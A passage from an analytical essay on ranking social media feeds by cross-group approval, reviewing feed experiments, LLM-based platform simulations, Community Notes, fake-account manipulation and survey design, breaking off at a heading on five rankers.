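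According to Sax (2022), in *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory*, research on news feeds has mostly ignored this tradition and drawn instead on liberal and deliberative theories of how people can resolve their disagreements rationally. Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, made a related objection to Ovadya's proposal, warning that it could interfere with processes a democracy may need to move forward. A movement for an unpopular right, for instance, has to divide people before it can persuade them. A ranking that requires approval from both sides would give the movement an audience only after it had largely won.

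Agonists have a good argument about what could be lost, but there is little evidence that showing readers more dissent benefits democracy much. *It Ain't Easy: Using Normatively Motivated News Diversification to Facilitate Policy Support* reports an experiment in which 715 people read news that varied in how much it featured alternative voices and how rousing its language was. Varying the voices had at best very small effects on support for policies, tolerance of opponents and political participation. The experiment was a single session, so it is weak evidence about the effects of years of exposure.

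#### Does the minimum rule make conflict better?

Supporters of bridging reply that they don't want agreement either. Stray (2021), in *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*, takes the idea of *conflict transformation* from peacebuilding. The paper's published version describes the purpose as making conflict more constructive, without suppressing or eliminating it. In a report for the Belfer Center, Ovadya likewise imagines Facebook rewarding posts that lead to good interactions between different audiences, "including around divisive topics".

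That aim is close to Sax's, since he also hopes to make conflict productive. Both sides of this argument could accept a feed full of fierce disagreement between people who respect each other. But when the minimum rule is applied to likes, it can't distinguish a post that both groups like because it argues fairly from one they both like because it takes no position, and the second kind is much easier to write. Used on likes across all subjects at once, the rule therefore rewards agreement and the avoidance of conflict more reliably than it rewards better conflict.

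Asking readers a different question might help. Suppose the platform asked whether the abortion post treats people who disagree fairly, and 65% of conservatives and 40% of liberals said yes. The post's minimum would rise from 0.05 to 0.40, though most liberals would reject its conclusion as firmly as before. A sneering post with the same conclusion might get 55% and 5%. If the program compared abortion posts only with each other, the fair post would rank above the sneering one, and the feed would reward something like what Stray has in mind.

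This depends on people being willing to call an opponent fair. Partisans who wanted to bury the post could answer "no" without reading it, and its score would fall back towards 0.05. The approach also wouldn't help the post about the police if the party that disbelieves the accusation thinks it is unfair to make it at all. A platform would need another way to get such claims into the feed, such as reserved places or a separate judgement of accuracy.

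## The case that feed ranking has little effect on polarisation

Sceptics doubt that the order of posts in a feed has much effect on affective polarisation, meaning how much political opponents dislike each other. Supporters of cross-group approval hope it will reduce this dislike, and some critics fear it will bury minority views, so both assume that feed order has real political effects. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Solomon Messing, a former Facebook researcher, points out that people use social media all over the world, yet affective polarisation has fallen in Britain, Germany and Japan. This is weak evidence because countries differ in so many other ways. The sceptics have better evidence from experiments in which changing people's feeds did not change their feelings about the other party.

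### Three changes to Meta's feeds in 2020

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran experiments that changed the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. Meta's researchers were on the team, but the academics had the final say over the analysis plan, and Meta could not block publication. Three of the experiments changed which posts people saw, each for three months.

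Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave people chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram. They spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends, but on both platforms they saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Neither affective nor issue polarisation changed significantly.

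Another experiment removed every reshared post from people's Facebook feeds. According to *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), participants saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan stories. They also knew less about the news, but their political opinions did not detectably change.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the popular idea that people need to get out of their bubbles. A Facebook classifier estimated each user's political leaning, and used the audience of each page and group to estimate its leaning. For half of the 23,377 participants, everything from sources on their own side was ranked lower in the feed, including family photos and recipes.

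| Share of what participants saw | Ordinary feed | Feed with like-minded sources lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Posts from sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Posts from sources on neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil posts, from any source | 3.15% | 2.81% |

The researchers preregistered eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarisation, and found no measurable effect on any of them. They also looked for effects within groups, such as very partisan people or those who saw the most politics. None of the 272 estimates was significant after correction for the number of tests. All the attitude surveys took place while the changed feed was still running, so an effect that faded after the change ended cannot explain the result.

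In all three experiments the estimated effect on affective polarisation was smaller than 0.03 SD, with a 95% interval of about 0.03 SD either side. A large effect on individuals is therefore very unlikely, but the experiments can't rule out one as small as the 0.027 SD that Stray and colleagues found, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

Nyhan and colleagues suggest that changing the feed didn't have a larger effect because politics is a small part of Facebook. For the median user, about 7% of posts were political. Participants also partly offset the change by interacting at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they still saw. Another possible reason is that the new feed was hardly less hostile. The average participant saw about seven uncivil posts a day instead of eight, out of more than 250.

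Leaving Facebook altogether is a much bigger change than any of these, and the evidence on its effects is less clear than people often suppose. In one experiment, people who deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections became less polarised on an overall index. Messing points out that the index included how much news people saw from their own side, which most political scientists would treat as a possible cause of polarisation. The effect on the index was no longer significant without that item, and the effects on affective polarisation were not significant.

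### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All the Meta experiments removed something from the feeds of people who had already used the ordinary feed, often for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also studied what happens when people start using an algorithmic feed. In the summer of 2023, X let people choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. The researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned them to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, which 4,965 people completed. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the assignment switched some people in each direction and left others on the feed they already used.

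The table shows the differences, in standard deviations (SD), between people who switched feeds and people who started on the same feed and kept it. Asterisks mark effects significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of X and engagement with it | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
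| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| Strength of partisanship and affective polarisation, combined | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Some of these changes are fairly large for seven weeks. The share of people who called the investigations unacceptable rose from about 20% to 25%, and people with the algorithmic feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. The changes seem to have come from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

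This experiment is therefore not evidence that feeds have no political effects. Gauthier and colleagues think the effects outlast the algorithm because it changes whom people follow. The algorithm showed people fewer posts from news organisations (11% of the feed, against 27% in the chronological feed) and more from political activists. People who switched to it began following more accounts run by conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they switched back. This could explain why switching off an algorithm does so little on X or Facebook. However, the people who started on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, and they may respond differently from other users.

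This explanation doesn't work for affective polarisation, because switching the algorithm on had no effect on it either. This is probably the sceptics' best single result. In Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter a few months earlier, political posts from the engagement-based feed made readers feel worse about their opponents immediately after reading. If those reactions built up, seven weeks of the algorithmic feed should have raised affective polarisation, but it didn't. Either the reactions fade quickly, or people react less when scrolling past such posts than when a researcher asks them to judge the posts one at a time.

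### How quickly warmer feelings fade

Research on other ways of reducing partisan dislike suggests that their effects often fade. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined 25 published studies of 77 treatments, such as correcting people's false beliefs about the other party or showing them party leaders calling for civility. On average, a treatment reduced animosity by 5.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Three-quarters of that reduction was gone after a week and nearly all of it after two, according to *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), a release from Westwood's university, Dartmouth.

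The team then ran two experiments of its own to test whether more treatment would help. One gave some of its 3,500 participants several treatments in a single sitting. The other, with more than 5,000 participants, repeated a treatment later as a "booster shot". Neither approach produced substantially larger or longer-lasting effects.

Simple arithmetic shows why repetition might achieve so little. Suppose a treatment takes 5.4 points off someone's animosity, a quarter of the effect survives each week, and the person gets the same treatment again every week. The total approaches

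5.4 × (1 + 0.25 + 0.25² + …) = 5.4 / 0.75 = 7.2 points

and stays there. Years of treatment would achieve only a third more than the first dose, and the benefit would disappear within weeks of stopping. If feeds work in the same way, nobody should expect the small effects in feed experiments to grow much as individuals go on using them. On the other hand, a platform ranks posts every day, so it could keep up a modest effect indefinitely, which a public-information campaign could not afford to do. Whether the figures carry over to feeds is a guess, since the treatments in the review were mostly short messages and exercises.

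Holliday and colleagues conclude that lasting change will require attention to the behaviour of political elites and to the "structural incentives" behind partisan conflict. Westwood blames political and media systems that reward outrage with votes and viewers. Ovadya gives a similar reason for changing how feeds rank posts. So the review counts against the idea that calmer posts will soothe their readers for long, but it gives some encouragement to people who want to change what politicians gain from attacks.

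### Simulated platforms

Outside researchers cannot rebuild a whole platform as an experiment, so some have simulated platforms, using language models as the users. Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam worked on two of these simulations, and their results support rather different conclusions.

Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-3.5 to simulate 500 social media users. Each had a profile taken from a respondent to a national election survey, with a party, an age, hobbies and preferred news sources. For one simulated day, the users read real headlines from 1 July 2020, shared stories, and liked and commented on each other's posts. The team repeated the day under three feed rankings. One of these, the bridging feed, ranked a post higher the more likes it received from members of the party opposed to its author's.

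| Feed | Average toxicity score | Comments that crossed party lines | Likes that crossed party lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular posts from followed accounts | 0.09 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Popular posts from everyone | 0.13 | 15% | 11% |
| Posts liked by the author's opponents | 0.07 | 66.5% | 41% |

The bridging feed had by far the most contact between the parties and the least toxicity, as measured by the Perspective classifier. This is encouraging because showing everyone the most popular posts increased both contact and toxicity.

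But the rule differs from cross-group approval because it ignores likes from the author's own side, so a Republican who attacks Republicans could reach the top on Democratic likes alone. The minimum rule would give that post a low score. The rule also favours Republican authors because it counts likes instead of taking a rate, and the simulated population, like Twitter's, contained more Democrats to like their posts. The simulation did not measure anyone's attitudes, so it can't show whether the friendlier conversations would have reduced polarisation.

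In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) ran a longer simulation with 500 users, this time played mainly by GPT-4o-mini, who could also choose whom to follow. Over 10,000 steps the users sorted themselves by party, and only about 8% of follower links crossed party lines. A tenth of the users gathered at least three-quarters of all followers, and strong partisans had slightly more followers and reposts than moderates. The researchers then tried six reforms, each in a more extreme form than a company would probably adopt.

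| Reform | What improved | What worsened or stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | Attention spread much more evenly | Extreme users gained more influence; no less sorting by party |
| Showing less of the most reposted content | Attention spread somewhat more evenly | No change in sorting or in partisans' advantage |
| Showing more from the other party | Very little | Users still engaged mostly with their own side |
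| Bridging | Partisans' advantage shrank substantially; about 13% of links crossed party lines | Attention became slightly more concentrated |
| Hiding follower and repost counts | Users followed and reposted more | No change in sorting, inequality or partisans' advantage |
| Hiding profiles | Very little | No real change |

Here "bridging" has yet another meaning, because the program showed users the posts that Perspective scored highest for qualities such as empathy and reasoning. Approval from either party did not affect the score. The program also chose only half of each feed, since five of the ten posts always came from accounts the user followed. The result therefore applies to scoring posts by what they say, and we can learn very little from it about cross-group approval. This reform still did better than the other five on both sorting and partisans' advantage.

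Larooij and Törnberg are more pessimistic, arguing that the problem lies in how networks grow. People repost what provokes them, reposts bring new followers, and those followers determine what spreads next. Half of each ordinary feed consisted of popular posts from strangers, so their claim that these patterns appeared without any recommendation algorithm isn't quite right. The chronological version is a better test of that claim because it removed the boost for popular posts, and users still sorted themselves by party.

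Törnberg and colleagues warn that the language models they use to simulate users tend to be more polite and articulate than real people. This is a serious fault in a study of toxicity, although the toxicity of their popular-posts feed was close to Twitter's. Their simulation also covered only a day, and its users never tried to work out what the algorithm rewarded, so it leaves out how real authors adapt. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns on their basic platform when they replaced GPT-4o-mini with two other models, so the patterns don't depend on one model, but all three could misrepresent people in the same way.

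Comparing a simulation with a real experiment is a better check. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) did this with 13,835 simulated users and three ways of getting people to see more verified news. When the researchers added news to the feeds, the simulated users engaged with it more, as real people had in a comparable study, and the effect for a given amount of added news was similar. The researchers recommend using simulations to choose which designs to test on people. That seems about right, because clicking on a news story is much simpler to imitate than coming to dislike the other party less, and a single match on news engagement doesn't show that the models can imitate that change in attitude.

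### What the null results leave open

None of the Meta or X experiments ranked posts by whether both sides approved of them. The changes they tested included chronological order, removing reshares and showing less from like-minded sources. The last of these is closest to exposure diversity, which Ovadya and Thorburn had already called doubtful as a route to bridging. Even if these changes have no effect on affective polarisation, others might. Piccardi and colleagues changed people's ratings of the other party within ten days by ranking hostile posts lower, and the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues found a small average reduction across its five rankers.

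Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, offer another explanation for the Meta results. Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, and Schroeder, a professor at Berkeley, say that attitudes people care about rarely respond to brief changes in a product. They recommend also asking people about particular bad experiences in their feeds, which respond more readily. The advice is sensible, but their explanation can't fully account for the null results, because Piccardi and colleagues found their effect in a shorter experiment with about a twentieth as many people as Nyhan and colleagues had. The difference probably has more to do with which posts the researchers moved. Better measures of experience also wouldn't show whether people dislike their opponents less, if that is the main question.

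### Effects that spread between users

Iyer and Schroeder's more important objection is that the Meta experiments changed only the participants' feeds. The ordinary ranking still influenced their friends, relatives, newspapers and politicians. Suppose a woman's new feed shows her fewer attacks on the other party, but her brother still sees them in his feed and repeats them at dinner. If the platform changed everyone's feed, he would see fewer attacks too, and would have fewer to repeat.

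Let D be the effect on a person of changing their own feed, and S the effect on them of changing everyone else's. In an experiment on a few thousand people scattered among millions, hardly anybody's friends are taking part. Both the treatment group and the control group live in the old world, so the comparison between them gives

effect in the experiment = D

but the company that launches the feed for everyone gets

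effect of a full launch = D + S

If D is one degree and S is three, the launch has an effect of four degrees, but the experiment measures only one of them. Adding more scattered participants would make the estimate of D more precise but would not help to estimate S.

Nobody knows how large S is. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, partly because of these network effects and because people who post would have new incentives. That is reasonable, but S could also be zero, or negative if politicians who lost attention online made up for it with harsher attacks on television. Messing says the data from the Meta experiments are too noisy to detect small effects that might compound, and he rejects Meta's claim that the results clear the company. The sceptics can't prove their case while S might be large, but that possibility isn't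 evidence that bridging works.

### Randomising whole communities

To measure S, researchers would have to change the feeds of people who influence each other. They could randomly assign communities of a platform's users, such as towns, to three conditions: everybody keeps the ordinary feed, everybody gets the new one, or a random half gets the new one. Three comparisons would then separate the effects.

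| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| People with the new feed and people with the ordinary feed, in the half-and-half communities | A person's own feed (D) |
| People with the ordinary feed in the half-and-half communities, and people in communities without the new feed | Other people's feeds, when half of them change |
| Communities where everybody has the new feed and communities where nobody has | Both together (D + S) |

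Such an experiment would have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 SD, an ordinary experiment with two equal groups needs about 35,000 people. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so a thousand people from one town provide less information than a thousand from all over the country. The standard correction multiplies the number of people by

1 + (people surveyed per community − 1) × correlation within communities

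With a correlation of only 0.01 and 1,000 people surveyed in each town, the multiplier is about 11, so the experiment needs about 380,000 people in 380 towns. Surveying 100 people per town reduces the total to about 70,000 people but requires nearly 700 towns. Asking the same people about their attitudes before the change would lower all of these numbers, because the researchers could adjust for each person's starting point.

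Towns are also poorly isolated from one another, because people follow relatives who have moved away, and people in every town may follow the same senator. Communities drawn from the network itself, so that most of the accounts people interact with are in their own community, would be better isolated. Politicians and national newspapers have readers in every community, so measuring how they respond may require comparing countries.

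Iyer and Schroeder say that nobody can design an experiment that randomly assigns entire communities to use or not use a platform for a long time. They may be right about taking a platform away, but changing its ranking is much easier. A company already planning to launch a new feed could introduce it region by region in random order and survey people in all the regions throughout, using those still waiting as the control group. The launch would have to be slow, perhaps a year or more, to give friends and authors time to respond. The company should also follow people who join during the launch, because they would not arrive with accounts the old algorithm had helped them choose.

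## Coverage, delay and manipulation in systems already in use

Platforms have already used approval from opposing groups, or something close to it, to order comments, judge news publishers and choose fact-checking notes. These systems need real people on both sides to react honestly. Often too few people react or they take too long, and some accounts belong to people pretending to be someone else.

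### Facebook's test on comments

In 2020 Facebook studied whether approval from politically varied users could help it rank comments on posts. The work is known outside the company through documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021. Ovadya and Thorburn cite an internal review of the second half of 2020 titled "Diverse Positive Motifs Can Improve Civic Conversations". A motif is a pattern of reactions, such as likes from both left-wing and right-wing users. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues' directory of the leaked documents, *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, lists a similar title, "Improving Civic Conversations With Conversational Motifs", which may be part of the same work.

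Comments with politically diverse approval drew fewer user reports and were of higher quality. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* lists less engagement with bullying comments and more "affiliative, helpful, and respectful language" among the signs of higher quality.

The figures on reports are weaker evidence than they look, because diverse approval and a low report rate both partly measure whether a comment annoyed one side. If a comment insults Republicans, few Republicans will like it and some will report it. A comment that insulted people who weren't reading the thread could do well on both measures. Engagement with bullying comments would also fall if the new order put them further down, where fewer people saw them. That is good for readers, but it doesn't mean that anyone wrote fewer of them. The finding about language is the most useful of the three,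 provided Facebook judged the wording separately from the reactions.

Comments are also easier to rank this way than a feed. Comments under a single post are mostly about the same subject, so ranking them by cross-group approval is less likely to hide a whole subject. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues found that such ranking could hide links on controversial topics. But the method needs people from both sides in the same thread. A local newspaper's page may attract both, while a candidate's page may have hardly any readers from the other party, leaving almost no cross-group approval to measure.

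What became of the project is harder to trace. In May 2022 Ovadya wrote only that there were "reasons to believe" Facebook had begun experiments that moved such comments up. In October 2023 Thorburn and Ovadya wrote in Nieman Lab that Facebook had used the core idea, though not in its main feed. Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system* explains that the company orders comments by predicting what each viewer will find interesting, using factors that include a comment's general relevance and popularity and the viewer's recent activity. A comment with 100 likes from one party is as popular as one with 50 from each, so these factors don't show whether Facebook kept the 2020 signal.

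### Scoring publishers and people

Facebook has applied a related idea to news publishers. In January 2018 it announced an effort to identify news sources that a broad range of people trust. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* lists these "broad trust" scores among the quality signals that Facebook has said it uses in ranking, and describes them as measuring the diversity of engagement.

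Scoring the publisher avoids most of the delay, because a new article can take its publisher's score as soon as it appears. This is less precise, since a careful report and a sloppy one from the same newspaper start with the same score. Most people who post on social media are not publishers and have no such record, so publisher scores could help rank news but would do little to rank the opinions of ordinary users.

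YourView, a non-profit website that ran in Australia before the 2013 federal election, explained policy proposals and let people vote on them, comment for or against them and vote on each other's comments. According to Ovadya and Thorburn, it gave each participant a credibility rating that depended mainly on how much support their comments drew from people who disagreed with them on the issue. Support from credible opponents counted for more, so each person's rating depended on everyone else's. The site published two results for each proposal, the plain percentage in favour and a "Public Wisdom" percentage that gave more credible participants more weight.

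A reputation of this kind rewards people for arguing in a way that opponents respect, and one bad day doesn't destroy it. It also gives new accounts very little influence. But because the definition is circular, two sets of accounts under the same control could take opposite positions and praise each other's comments, and each would appear to have won over its opponents. To catch this, a platform would have to notice that most of the praise came from within one small group.

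### Why a note waits for the other side

Community Notes has used the rule on a much larger scale, though to select notes rather than to rank the feed. Ovadya reports that in Twitter's own early surveys of American users, most respondents, including people from across the political spectrum, found the selected notes somewhat or extremely helpful. He also cites a 2021 paper by Allen and colleagues, which found that the ratings of a large enough group of users matched those of professional fact-checkers fairly closely.

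Allen and colleagues also found that notes earned higher helpfulness ratings when more of the ratings came from people on the same political side. This suggests that raw ratings partly depended on who rated the notes. Ovadya presents the finding as support for the system, but it seems to be better evidence that the system needs its correction for viewpoint.

These results come from a small early version of the system and cover only the notes that passed. A strict rule can select excellent notes and still leave most misleading posts without one. This is a particular risk on divisive subjects such as immigration, where X publishes a much smaller share of proposed notes than on scams.

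A good note can wait a long time to be shown because support from one side alone adds little to its score. The table uses the same simplifying assumptions as the earlier examples. The penalty on the note's score works like nine extra ratings, and the penalty on its viewpoint is a fifth as strong. X shows a note once its score reaches 0.40.

| Ratings so far | Note's score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|
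| 20 "helpful" from A | 0.12 | No |
| 100 "helpful" from A | 0.13 | No |
| 20 "helpful" from A, 1 "helpful" from B | 0.29 | No |
| 20 "helpful" from A, 2 "helpful" from B | 0.39 | No |
| 20 "helpful" from A, 3 "helpful" from B | 0.45 | Yes |
| As above, plus 2 "not helpful" from B | Just under 0.40 | No |

Adding three supporters from B raises the note's score above the threshold, while adding eighty from A barely changes it. With only one rating from B, the score could not exceed about 0.31, however many members of A approved.

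How soon a note appears therefore depends on the slower group. Suppose the note receives 20 ratings an hour from members of A and one every two hours from members of B. If they all find it helpful, it reaches the threshold after four hours, with 80 ratings from A and two from B. Doubling the number of raters from A would not make it appear sooner. Meanwhile, the misleading post can keep spreading. X could shorten the wait by asking members of B to rate the note as soon as A's support became clear, though it would have to interrupt them.

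The last row of the table is more worrying, because two unfavourable ratings from B take the note down again although 23 of its 25 raters found it helpful. The full program also filters raters and repeatedly recalculates their positions, so the numbers for a real note would differ. But any rule that requires approval from the side with fewer raters gives those few people a great deal of power, and someone who wants to control which notes appear has a reason to pose as one of them.

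### Fake accounts on the other side

People already use false identities to manipulate feeds. *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* (Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri, 2023) describes networks of "sock puppets", centrally controlled accounts that pretend to be independent people. These networks are meant to look like a mass movement and to make ranking systems treat a message as popular. One network on Twitter promoted the story that Sudanese internet users opposed sending their former president, Omar al-Bashir, to the International Criminal Court. In Ethiopia, trolls reportedly posed as members of different ethnic groups to stir up tension between them.

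None of these was an attack on a cross-group approval score, but attackers would have reason to use the Ethiopian tactic against one. Requiring approval from both sides defeats the simplest kind of manipulation, in which a party's supporters, real or fake, like their own side's posts in large numbers. An attacker would also need accounts that the system counts as members of the other group.

Simple arithmetic shows how many. Suppose n real members of the less approving group have seen a post, a share p of them like it, and the attacker wants the group's approval rate to look like q. If every fake account likes the post, the number needed is

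fake accounts = n × (q − p) / (1 − q)

In the earlier example, 10% of B liked the divisive post P and 34% liked the bridging post Q. With 100 real viewers in B, the attacker needs 37 fake accounts to lift P above Q under the minimum rule. If only 20 members of B have seen P, eight are enough.

The size of group A doesn't appear in the formula. On a platform with 900 members of A and 100 of B, P leads Q by 264 likes, so reversing a ranking by total likes would take 265 fake accounts. Reversing the ranking by minimum approval still takes only 37. A ranking by total likes gets harder to overturn as the whole audience grows, whereas the security of a ranking by minimum approval depends on the smallest group, which could be very small on a platform where one party has few supporters.

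Ovadya and Thorburn expect attackers to try fake or manipulated accounts, and leave open whether bridging would be more or less vulnerable than existing systems. Judging by the arithmetic, this depends mostly on how hard it is to pass as a member of the other group. If the platform asks people for their party, an attacker only has to give one false answer. If it learns people's positions from their behaviour, an attacker first has to act like a member of that group for a while. This gives Community Notes some protection, because rating a note takes thought. In a feed, where a like takes a fraction of a second, an account could build a convincing history in an afternoon.

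#### Defences and their costs

Dropping raters who often disagree with the provisional results, as Community Notes did in 2022, removes careless raters and clumsy attackers. A patient attacker could still agree with other raters on obvious cases and save dishonest ratings for the few notes they want to influence.

Another defence is to look for accounts that act together. Large platforms have invested heavily in this, but Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri point out that they have done so unevenly across the world, and that smaller platforms may lack the money or skill. One attraction of cross-group approval is that it can work in countries where software handles the local languages badly. But if those countries also get less protection against fake accounts, the score will be least trustworthy in some of the places where its supporters most want to use it.

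Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri prefer changing a platform's design to responding to each campaign separately. They cite WhatsApp, where inflammatory rumours spread much less after the company gradually reduced how many groups a person could forward a message to at once. The limit works without anyone having to decide which accounts are fake. A feed could similarly limit how many approvals from one account count towards cross-group scores each day. An attacker would then need more accounts to influence many posts, but the limit would not stop a group from targeting a single post.

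Organisers of a consultation can also control who takes part and check, at least roughly, participants' identities, whereas almost anyone can open an account on a public platform. Ovadya notes that the United Nations has used software called Remesh to find views that people shared across the divides of war-torn Libya. On open social media, coordinated networks worked to undermine UN-led peace efforts in Libya, and researchers traced networks active there to Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Russia. Success in an invited consultation is therefore weak evidence that the same score would resist manipulation on a public platform.

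### Real likes for copied posts

People can exploit a ranking system without fake likes, by drawing reactions from real users. In 2019 Facebook found that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, their main tactic was to copy posts that had already drawn a lot of engagement elsewhere.

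If feeds ranked posts by cross-group approval, such pages would look for posts that had pleased both parties, such as those about rescued dogs or grateful soldiers, and repost them. Ovadya and Thorburn ask what "bridging-bait" would look like, and this is probably the easiest kind to produce. It is less harmful than copied outrage, but it would take up places in the feed without helping anyone understand an opponent. If the platform also scored publishers, a page could build a good reputation by posting about dogs and then use it to promote political posts.

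A check for copied material would catch some of this, but not original posts that flatter everybody. Those would be hard to penalise because they break no rules. To discourage them, a platform would have to ask users for something more specific than a like.

### What a like can tell a feed

Community Notes raters answer a fairly clear question, whether a note is helpful. A like is more ambiguous, especially on a political post, because a conservative and a liberal might like the same post for incompatible reasons. For example, a sarcastic post could win approval from both sides if half its readers take it literally.

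Likes also come from an unrepresentative set of people. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a paper by industry and university researchers, observes that a small fraction of users commonly produces most of a platform's engagement. Suppose 1,000 members of B see a post and 60 like it, including 50 who like almost everything. The 6% approval rate then mostly reflects the habits of those 50 rather than the opinions of the other 950. Even millions of likes can be poor evidence of what most of a group thinks.

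The alternative is to ask people directly, and many platforms do this with short questions about individual posts, such as whether a post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms in the workshop behind the paper were already using such surveys. The platform chooses at random whom to ask, which makes the answers more representative and much harder to fake.

Suppose B has 10,000 real members, of whom 10% would approve of P, and an attacker has 37 fake accounts in the group. When the platform counts likes, all 37 accounts can find P and like it, which is enough to move P above Q if only 100 real members have seen it. If the platform instead asks a random sample of B, it will seldom pick any of the 37, and the expected approval rate rises only from 10% to about 10.3%. The attacker would need more than 3,600 accounts to raise it to 34%.

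The protection is weaker if most real members ignore the question. If one real member in twenty answers but every fake account does, the expected rate rises to about 16%, which is still well short of Q. To judge a survey's security, a platform therefore has to know who answered as well as how many people it asked.

Surveys bring back the problem of delay. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 10% from 34% approval in group B, the platform needs about 43 answers from that group for each post. To have the same chance of distinguishing 30% from 34%, it needs more than 2,100. Very few posts have enough viewers for that, and by the time one does, the platform has already made most of its decisions about how to rank it.

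Platforms therefore train models to predict how people would answer. One company at the workshop reported that the predictions typically had a correlation of around 0.2 with the real answers, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation in individual answers, though better results were possible in some cases. Predicting a whole group's average answer should be easier, because errors tend to cancel out unless the whole group shares them. Several platforms also noticed that the same model performed differently on different kinds of content, such as cats and politics, which a feed ranked by cross-group approval has to compare with each other. A platform would need to collect extra answers about political posts and check the predictions separately for each side.

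Early approval can also mislead because the audience changes as a post spreads. Ovadya and Thorburn warn that a post may help bridge a divide when one person sees it but not when ten million do. A mild joke about both parties might please the author's followers, who know her, but offend strangers. To catch this, a platform would have to keep measuring approval as the post reached new people instead of fixing its score after the first hundred reactions.

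One possible design, roughly the one X piloted in 2025, uses likes to find promising posts and careful ratings to confirm them. This limits the number of people the platform has to interrupt. But posts that get few likes early on never reach the second stage, so the system would miss a good explanation that people read without pressing anything. The pilot's ratings also did not affect a post's reach, so people had little reason to manipulate them. Even if those ratings were honest, they would be weak evidence of how people would behave once high scores increased a post's reach. The experiment by Stray and colleagues doesn't provide this evidence either, because its Diverse Approval feed used a language model's predictions of approval instead of real likes.

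A feed has an easier task than Community Notes in one respect, because it can draw on many posts. When a note fails to reach the threshold, a particular misleading post stays uncorrected, and a good note on another post does not fix that. Ovadya and Thorburn ask whether platforms contain enough posts with diverse approval to make a difference. If a feed scores 3,500 candidates to fill 35 places, it needs only one in a hundred, so the score could miss most of the good bridging posts and still fill the feed. It is harder to ensure that some of the posts it finds are about politics.

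## The experiment that compared five rankers over six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is the closest thing to a field test of cross-group approval in ordinary feeds. Stray and colleagues released its results in March 2026. They compared five rankers with the platforms' own ranking on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. One of the five, Diverse Approval, showed people political posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.

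The project began as a contest with prize money. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement, the contest drew 21 entries, and the judges picked eight finalists. Three of those went on to the experiment. The researchers chose the other two rankers themselves and built them on classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, which paid part of the cost.

### How the researchers changed the feeds

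Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened a feed, the extension sent the first 45 to 50 posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder posts, remove them or add new ones before sending them back. Advertisements, and photos and videos without text, stayed in place. The extension did not change posts further down or anything people saw on their phones. The server returned the control group's posts in their original order. The researchers set the server to take half a second for every group, so that a slower feed could not explain any difference between groups.

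Finding participants was hard. More than 250,000 people started a screening survey for Americans who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. Of these, 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 both kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. The researchers randomly assigned about 2,700 people to the control group and between 1,300 and 1,450 to each ranker. The second survey, in the week before the election of 5 November 2024, received 5,700 responses, and the last, in January 2025, received 3,739. The researchers had allowed for as many as 12,000 in the preregistration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024).

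Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the groups, so the groups remain comparable. But the researchers measured how each person's answers changed over time, which they could only do for people who answered the first survey and a later one. About 53% of the sample did, so the findings on polarisation rest on roughly 5,000 of the 9,386 people.

The five rankers started at different times. The two Jigsaw rankers ran from 6 September until February, but technical delays held up the other three until early October on X and Reddit and until 21 October on Facebook. When people in the Diverse Approval group answered the second survey, they had been using the new feed for about four weeks on X and one or two weeks on Facebook. That survey supplied about 60% of the responses to the two later surveys, and the researchers estimated a single effect for both. The result for Diverse Approval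 is therefore mostly about the first month, with some evidence from the third and fourth.

### The five rankers

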